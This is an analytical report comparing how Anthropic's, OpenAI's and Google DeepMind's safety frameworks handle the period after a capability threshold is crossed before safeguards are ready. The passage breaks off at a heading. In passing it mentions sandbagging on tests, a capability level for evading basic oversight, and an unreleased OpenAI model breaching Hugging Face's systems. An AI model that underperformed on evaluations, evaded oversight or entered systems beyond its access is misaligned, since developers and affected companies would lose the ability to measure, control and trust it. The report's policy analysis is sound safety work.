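# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Promise to Do When a Capability Threshold Is Crossed Before Safeguards Are Ready

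## The three frameworks and the gap between a threshold and its safeguards

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage the most severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework.

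The frameworks share the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before the developer does Z." X is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer sets in advance. Z may be public release, use by the developer's own staff, or further training. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must keep a model with that ability under strong security controls, and must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company.

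This form of commitment lets a developer put off costly safeguards until a model warrants them, so it works only if the safeguards are ready when a model reaches the threshold. If they aren't, there is a safeguard gap, a period in which the dangerous ability exists without the required safeguards.

### What each framework covers

All three frameworks include two kinds of safeguard. Safeguards against misuse apply to a model that outsiders can use. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), and checks on users' identities. Security safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without classifiers. The frameworks also cover, in varying detail, misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's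 intentions.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of a known kind, and the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold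 gain in a year, the doubled pace would produce a gain of about 81-fold.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each capability threshold to a set standard of protection. The most important was the ASL-3 Standard, which combines deployment measures against misuse with security measures against theft of model weights. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, reasoning that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. For each threshold, the new policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones. The recommendations are more demanding at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy still links thresholds to safeguards, but many of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations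 that do not bind Anthropic.

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal alone. In self-improvement, a model is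 High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the current version, models that reach High capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models that reach Critical capability also need them during development. The framework doesn't list safeguards for Critical models. Instead, in all three areas, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified some.

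The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are critical capability levels. Google DeepMind defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Three levels cover misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, for cyber attacks, and for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind still labels exploratory. Two more cover AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the higher one when it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The current version, 3.1, added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

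Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from RAND, a research organisation. It recommends level 2+ for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for accelerated research and level 4 for automated research. It may also accept other security measures that it assesses as adequate, for instance because they match those of similar models. For deployment, it sets out a procedure instead of a fixed list of safeguards. Staff develop safeguards, test them, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides.

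These are company policies, and each company can rewrite its own. Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework". Some laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now require large developers to publish a framework, but at least two of the companies handle legal compliance in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents.

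### Versions and dates

The texts change often, so any statement about what a company has promised needs a date. Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and the page still lists version 3.4 as current. The latest version listed on Google DeepMind's website is 3.1. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 2.0 with an aim of telling governments about unmitigated risks. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3.0 as a widening of the risk areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside newsletter's analysis, notes that version 3.1 came without a press release. It rates the update an improvement but calls the new governance section thin.

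OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The briefing followed a breach in which an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses the milder phrase "evolve our Preparedness Framework". Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the documents it wants before large training runs. The posts on its *Safety* news page up to 9 November include no new version, so the April 2025 text seems to remain in force.

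| Framework | Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards; less prescriptive ASL-3 requirements |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold for help to state programmes; two AI research thresholds in place of one |
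| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security, without protection against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, to request outside review of Risk Reports |
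| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New wording of the threshold for automated research; narrower circulation of unredacted Risk Reports |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas |
| | Rewrite | Announced 18 August 2026 | Not among OpenAI's safety posts up to 9 November 2026 |
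| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Aim of informing governments about unmitigated risks |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Wider risk areas |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels; security level 2+ for misuse thresholds |

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. That text was still in place on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

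### Why the gap arises

Developers find out what a model can do by testing it at intervals. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first external release and runs lighter checks after later rounds of training. OpenAI tests before deployment, and also tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of its test intervals from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. The change was probably sensible, but it meant that a model could have an ability for longer before anyone measured it.

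A test can also miss an ability the model already has. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools and techniques for getting the same model to do more. A released model can therefore turn out to be over a threshold without further training.

A model's abilities also do not always grow smoothly between tests. Anthropic's original policy dealt with this through a safety margin, requiring tests to give warning while models were still a factor of six in scaling short of the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed number in version 2.0, saying that the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large the margin should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities relevant to misalignment "might change suddenly with scale". Google DeepMind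 sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches one, and may test more often if progress is shrinking the margin.

Astra shows how short the warning can be. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

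Safeguards are engineering projects and take time to build. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described four layers of ASL-3 deployment safeguards that its teams were still building: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and deeper monitoring, and after-the-fact detection of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions). The accompanying security plan had seventeen headings, which included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping the offices for surveillance devices. Many of the security measures already existed, but others required changing how the whole company worked.

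OpenAI had the same experience under more pressure. Eleven days after the Astra finding, it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they could meet the new security standard, and that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Sometimes the developer has not yet decided what the safeguards will be. Google DeepMind says it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold, based on the threats at that time. OpenAI's framework leaves the Critical standard to be written later, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on the protections future models will need. Waiting is defensible because a list drawn up years ahead may protect against the wrong attack, but it means the developer may have to design the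 safeguards as well as build them after the threshold is crossed. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. That shortens the gap if the forecast is right, but helps little if a model's capabilities increase unexpectedly.

### What a rule for the gap has to settle

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at the end of February. On 12 March, tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, which crosses a threshold in the developer's framework. The classifiers and new weight security that the framework calls for are due on 20 June. Delaying public release for those fourteen weeks is relatively easy, but the weights are already on the developer's servers, where a thief could copy them. The developer's engineers also want to use the model for their own work, and the next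 training run, which builds on it, is due to begin in April.

An interim provision is a rule for those fourteen weeks, and a complete one has five parts. The trigger is the event that obliges the developer to act, which could be the result of 12 March or an earlier moment when staff could no longer rule the ability out. The standard of protection determines whether the temporary measures must be as safe as the missing safeguards or only as safe as the developer finds acceptable. Limits on training determine whether the April run may start. Approval rules determine who may decide to go ahead, and notice rules determine whom the developer must tell and how soon. In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" during such a period, but it left this promise out of version 3.0.

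## When a developer must act as though a threshold has been crossed

In the example above, the developer's duties began on 12 March, when tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Real test results are often less clear. A model may answer written questions about a pathogen well but plan laboratory work badly, or experts may disagree about whether its answers would help anyone. The developer needs a rule for such cases. From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic had to add safeguards unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold. In most cases, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, under its current policy, Anthropic must add the full safeguards only once they conclude that a model has reached the threshold, though some lesser duties start sooner.

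### Anthropic's ruling-out standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had fully assessed. A model qualified if its test scores rose as much as they normally would with four times the training computation, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

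In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. For the first of four parts, threat modeling, Anthropic had to map the most likely and most damaging combinations of attacker, method and harm, and argue that it had not left out any that carried substantial risk. It then had to run evaluations that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores were not the result of badly designed tests.

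The third part was elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using fine-tuning, expert prompting and extra software. It also had to test versions without safety training, because a model that refuses questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them. The last part was an informal forecast of how much further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full assessment. Otherwise, a model could pass in January and cross the threshold in March, with no test due until summer.

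The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. If they decided it was not, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", move to ASL-3, and check whether the model needed the next level of safeguards.

This standard can lead a developer to apply safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk. It accepted the possibility of unnecessary safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

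Another footnote covered models that tested just below the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer could limit their further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were in place. This was sensible, since a fourfold increase could take such a model well over the threshold. But the officer could also let training continue as normal, because the footnote did not require a limit.

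### What Anthropic must determine under the current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no general rule for a model that the company cannot rule out. Several duties start only when Anthropic itself reaches a conclusion:

- If it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.
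- If it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and it has cut important information from the public version of its Risk Report, it must get an outside review of the report.
- If it has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

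Some of the wording is still cautious. The duty to publish applies to a model that "could" pose greater risks, and the sabotage threshold covers systems for which sabotage is "plausible". Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and discuss in it whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds, so it can't put off the question indefinitely. But Anthropic no longer has to treat a model as able to help make weapons when it is unsure whether the model can.

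The duties to delay and to get an outside review both depend on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has reworded repeatedly. Version 2.2 had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The higher one required AI progress to accelerate until one year brought as much as two years had at the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one would be roughly 1,000-fold.

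Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a single threshold that can be crossed in the two ways described earlier, by replacing the research staff at no more than five times the cost or by doubling the pace of progress. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compares the pace only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

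Suppose AI progress used to be ninefold a year, but easy improvements have run out and people working without AI would now manage only threefold. With AI's help, progress stays at ninefold. That is two years of threefold progress in one year, so AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, and Anthropic could have counted this as a crossing under version 3.1. Under version 3.4 it would not count, because progress would have to reach about 81-fold a year, which is two years' worth at the old ninefold rate.

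Anthropic explains that steady progress of this kind may continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development. It adds that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is reasonable, but the change delays the trigger. In the example, AI already accounts for half the pace of progress, yet neither duty starts unless the models can also replace the whole research staff.

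### How OpenAI finds that a model is High or Critical

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment. They test a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score indicating that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that recommends safeguards and release decisions.

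OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so a high score alone does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold. The group may find that the model has crossed it or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not High or Critical and recommend nothing further.

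OpenAI's framework does not require the company to show that a model is far below a threshold, and gives no provisional status to a model waiting for a deep dive. OpenAI promises to start work early on safeguards for a model that "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and it must add safeguards during development for a model "forecasted to reach" Critical. Neither phrase clearly applies when OpenAI merely cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. If experts gave a model a 20% chance of being Critical, Anthropic's old standard would have required safeguards, but under OpenAI's text the model would be hard to describe as likely or forecast to be Critical. OpenAI is more cautious about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests. One response it lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability.

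OpenAI has gone further than its framework clearly requires. It reports in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened controls on Astra once it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI could be less cautious with a later model unless the framework rewrite that Axios reported makes this practice a rule.

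The way a threshold is defined can also delay a finding that a model has crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objects that it requires a model to automate attacks or the search for security flaws. AI might greatly help human hackers before it can do either.

One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement also has a built-in delay, because a model meets it only after speeding up research for several months. Over that period, the model must produce each generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent better than human scientists. A model that meets either test has reached the Critical threshold.

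### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) relies on early warning evaluations, tests built around specific threats. The company sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical capability levels. They are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind tied the alert threshold to a set of evaluations, but under version 3.1 it may also draw on expert assessments and other information.

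When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". It then draws up and applies a response plan, usually centred on the framework's security and deployment safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

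There can be a good reason to move the alert threshold. A model might do very well on a written test long before it could help anyone in a laboratory, and an alert that goes off too early wastes effort. However, the company that would have to pay for the safeguards decides whether the alert was premature, and the framework doesn't require outside approval.

An alert also does not oblige Google DeepMind to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It triggers an assessment and a plan, whereas failing Anthropic's old test triggered the full safeguards. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development.

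For misalignment, Google DeepMind may have to act on doubt alone. A model reaches the tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness when it can learn enough about its own situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that without further safeguards the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable.

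### The same model under each text

Suppose the developer in the earlier example had tested unfinished versions of its model several times before 12 March. Its safeguards take 100 days to build, so work that starts on 12 March ends on 20 June. The table shows which duty each test result would trigger, and how long the model would lack safeguards after 12 March if the developer began building them on the day of that result.

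| Date | Result | Duty that starts | Safeguards ready | Days without safeguards after 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Mixed scores; staff cannot show that the model is far below the threshold | Anthropic, version 2.2: treat the model as over the threshold | 25 April | 44 |
| 5 February | Scores pass the alert threshold | Google DeepMind: assess the risk and apply a response plan | 16 May | 65 |
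| 19 February | The model looks likely to cross | OpenAI: start work on safeguards | 30 May | 79 |
| 12 March | Tests and experts confirm the ability | OpenAI: have safeguards in place before release; Anthropic, version 3.4: apply its planned protections | 20 June | 100 |

Each day of warning shortens the gap by a day, and 100 days of warning would close it. The order of the dates is an assumption, because none of the companies quantifies how far below a threshold its early trigger lies. Google DeepMind might respond to the February alert by moving the alert threshold, in which case building would start later. The last row assumes a developer starts from nothing, but Anthropic already has ASL-3 protections for this kind of threat.

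Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to treat the gap as starting on 15 January. Its promise to reduce interim risk would therefore have applied for the full 100 days, including the eight weeks before anyone had confirmed the danger.

### Developers as judges of their own models

In all of these texts, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A finding that it has can delay a product or a training run, so staff have a reason to read unclear results favourably. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind itself writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

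The developers mainly respond that nobody can yet write a test that would make judgment unnecessary. Anthropic's original policy specified its tests in advance, but the company dropped that approach in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

The companies also describe outside checks. OpenAI will work with third-party evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and third-party evaluation is "available and feasible". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on independent external safety testing. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company and asks them to publish their disagreements.

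These checks are useful, but the developer usually decides when they apply. Anthropic automatically requires outside review only after it has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated research. If it wrongly concludes that a model does not, the review most likely to catch the mistake would not be required automatically. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review without such a finding, which partly fixes the problem. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is adequate.

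Anthropic also made the decision under the old ruling-out standard, but that standard made it harder to interpret the evidence in a biased way. To avoid the safeguards, staff had to argue in writing that the model was far from the threshold, and colleagues and outside experts could challenge that argument. If a company needs safeguards only after finding that a model has crossed the threshold, it can avoid them by not reaching a conclusion.

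## What protection must be in place in the meantime

The developer in the example accepts on 12 March that its model is over the threshold, but its classifiers and weight security won't be ready for another fourteen weeks. Anthropic had a written rule for this situation from October 2024 until February 2026. The current OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks have no equivalent. Both companies mostly rely on delaying release until the safeguards are good enough, which is sound for a new model but gives little guidance on one that customers already use.

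### Anthropic's interim clause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to "deploy or store" a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds for ordinary protections to suffice, or if it had crossed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model that crossed a threshold before those safeguards were ready met neither condition, so the rule, read literally, would have stopped Anthropic from even keeping the weights on its own servers. Under an exception in Section 6.2, if Anthropic could not immediately provide the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

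Anthropic would start with interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve any that provided "the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard" but were faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic gave three examples for a model in public use. It could block certain responses. It could send questions on a dangerous subject, such as viruses, to a less capable model and let the new model answer the rest. Or it could make its automated monitoring more sensitive, which would catch more attackers but also flag more legitimate users, such as biology students. Its example for protecting the model's weights was to keep them on a single-purpose, isolated network, which is presumably quicker to secure than a whole company.

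A footnote added that if several options met the safety criteria, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. The effect on customers therefore counted only when choosing among options that were already safe enough.

If interim measures could not "adequately mitigate risk", Anthropic promised stronger restrictions. It would withdraw a model that lacked deployment safeguards, replace it with one below the threshold, and bring it back once the standard was met. If the missing safeguards were for security, Anthropic would delete the weights. (The same clause also stopped it from training comparable models until the security standard was in place.)

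A company can reverse a withdrawal, but it would have to train a deleted model again. Deletion also does nothing about a copy that someone has already stolen. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions only rarely, because interim protections would usually be available. They are also likely to be rare because a company has a strong incentive to conclude that its isolated network is good enough when the alternative is destroying a model it has just trained. The threat of deletion was probably more useful as a reason to build the security early than as a step the company would carry out.

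The clause applied only to missing ASL-3 safeguards. For its higher thresholds, such as substantial help to state weapons programmes, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet fully specified. It promised to specify them before training or deploying any model that reached those thresholds, but had no interim rule for a model that reached one unexpectedly. Interim protection was also incomplete at the lower threshold for automated research, which required ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. None of Anthropic's examples of interim measures could replace that argument.

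### Can a stopgap be as good as the standard?

If an interim measure gives the same assurance as the ASL-3 Standard, it's hard to see why the standard is still unmet, especially since Anthropic stopped prescribing particular controls in October 2024 and began to specify results. To meet the deployment standard, it had to show, among other things, that it had mapped the threats, built several layers of defence, tested them with mock attackers and could repair breaches quickly. Any set of measures that passed would meet the standard, however fast Anthropic had built it. The security example is circular because Anthropic described the isolated network as one "that meets the ASL-3 Standard", so weights stored there would already have the required protection.

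The clause may mean that interim measures are as safe as the full safeguards but less useful. Anthropic wrote that its deployment standards aim to balance beneficial use against the risk of catastrophic misuse. Blocking every answer about virology may be as safe as using a well-trained classifier, but it also blocks answers that vaccine researchers need. Most of Anthropic's examples fit this reading, because they are blunt measures that work by taking something away from users. If so, the clause was demanding, because Anthropic would have to keep the same level of safety even if its models were less useful to customers until the full safeguards were ready.

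Another possibility is that interim measures are as protective as the full standard but less well documented. Full approval required a report with evidence on each criterion. The security standard also called for independent testing and audit plans, and Anthropic expected meeting it to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. A company can isolate a network long before it has hired those people. But "assurance" normally means grounds for confidence, which the missing tests and audits would supply. A filter that nobody has attacked may be as strong as one that has survived months of testing, but the developer has less reason to be confident in it.

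The usefulness reading fits the wording better. But the clause did not require a report or testing before an interim measure could start, so in practice Anthropic could have relied on measures that were quick but untested.

### What counted as acceptable, and for how long

Anthropic did not quantify "acceptable" risk, but it explained elsewhere in the policy that the required safeguards were "intended to mitigate risk" to acceptable levels. So the acceptable risk during the gap was roughly the risk that would remain with ASL-3 in place. This benchmark is stricter than the word "acceptable" suggests, because Anthropic could not decide to tolerate more risk for a few weeks.

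However, the ASL-3 Standard did not set numerical requirements either. Anthropic deliberately left open how many hours the mock attackers should spend, how much access they should have, and what would count as a pass. The security standard also did not require protection against theft by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not make these groups much more dangerous. An interim network did not have to keep them out either.

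The only deadline was the word "promptly". The policy set no date by which interim measures had to start or by which the full safeguards had to replace them, although it did include time limits elsewhere. Anthropic aimed to finish a capability assessment within about a month, and it had to re-approve the full safeguards every year. If a filter took ten days to build, the clause didn't clearly require Anthropic to take the model offline in the meantime. Having no end date for interim measures is harmless if they match the standard, but if they fall short, the extra risk grows with every week they stay in use.

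The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a measure was good enough. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, either of them could settle the question, and Anthropic would try to clarify the wording in the next update.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer's finished classifiers would stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, whatever form the attempts took. As a quick substitute, the developer blocks any answer that names a pathogen on a list. This filter stops 99.5% of direct questions, but only 60% of attempts by attackers who split the work into ordinary-looking laboratory questions that name no pathogen. Over the fourteen weeks there are 1,000 attempts, 800 direct and 200 disguised.

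| Protection | Direct attempts that succeed | Disguised attempts that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished classifiers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Pathogen filter | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Pathogen filter, with laboratory questions sent to a weaker model | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The filter is twice as good as the classifiers against direct questions but forty times worse against disguised ones, so it fails Anthropic's test. The developer then sends all laboratory questions to an older model below the threshold, and only 2% of disguised attempts get useful help. The total falls to 8, which is lower than it would be with the classifiers.

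Whether this gives "the same level of assurance" depends on whether successful attempts are counted in total or by attack route. The total is lower, but twice as many disguised attempts succeed. Attackers can also choose their route, and if they all learn to disguise their questions, 20 of the 1,000 attempts will succeed, compared with 10 against the classifiers. Comparing the measures route by route is safer and fits the ASL-3 requirement to map the ways an attacker could misuse the model. But the clause did not rule out letting a strong defence on one route make up for a weak one on another.

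The developer would not know these percentages in practice. Suppose its testers make 50 disguised attempts and none succeeds. This would happen about 61% of the time if the true failure rate were 1% and about 36% if it were 2%, so the result barely helps to tell an adequate measure from one that fails twice as often. The footnote about customers matters here because a company that can't tell which of two measures is safer can treat both as safe enough and pick the one that customers will notice less.

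### What replaced the clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the interim clause, including the promises to withdraw models and delete weights, and no version through 3.4 restored it. Anthropic now relies on its company plans, industry recommendations and a duty to publish its reasoning about risks and benefits.

The change matters less than it might seem at the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, because the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic plans to keep under version 3.4 already exist. Anthropic would not have to wait for them when a new model crosses this threshold.

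A gap is more likely at the higher thresholds. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends that developers be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to break through, which would probably require security near level 4 on the RAND scale. If Anthropic carries out its plan but falls short of the recommendation, the policy does not require temporary measures to make up the difference, so the shortfall could last for years without Anthropic breaking any promise.

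Anthropic's plans for automated research are more ambitious. It intends to complete "moonshot" security projects, log all critical AI development activity and use AI to analyse the logs. It sets many such targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes the goals there as public but not "hard commitments". The policy doesn't include a substitute for a project that is unfinished when a model crosses the threshold.

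The regular Risk Reports are the main check. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after its safegu​ards and, where relevant, discuss whether it meets the recommended standard. It must then explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also track and report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards described in an earlier report. Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to fill a temporary shortfall with something equally good, but now it must disclose and explain the shortfall instead.

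The disclosure may come late, because a fourteen-week gap could open and close between two Risk Reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, which should reveal some gaps at release. But it need not include the judgment about benefits in that analysis.

The new approach lets outsiders read and dispute Anthropic's reasoning, whereas the old clause let the company call a risk acceptable without publicly weighing it against anything. But a large enough benefit could now justify almost any shortfall in the stopgap, which the old test did not allow, and Anthropic estimates both the benefits and the risks.

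Anthropic still promises to wait for safeguards in some cases, depending on what its rivals do. One, described earlier, is when it has a clear lead. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a model at the automated-research threshold can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay development and deployment until it can. This duty does not apply if even one such competitor falls short of that standard. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also said that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

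### OpenAI's rule against release

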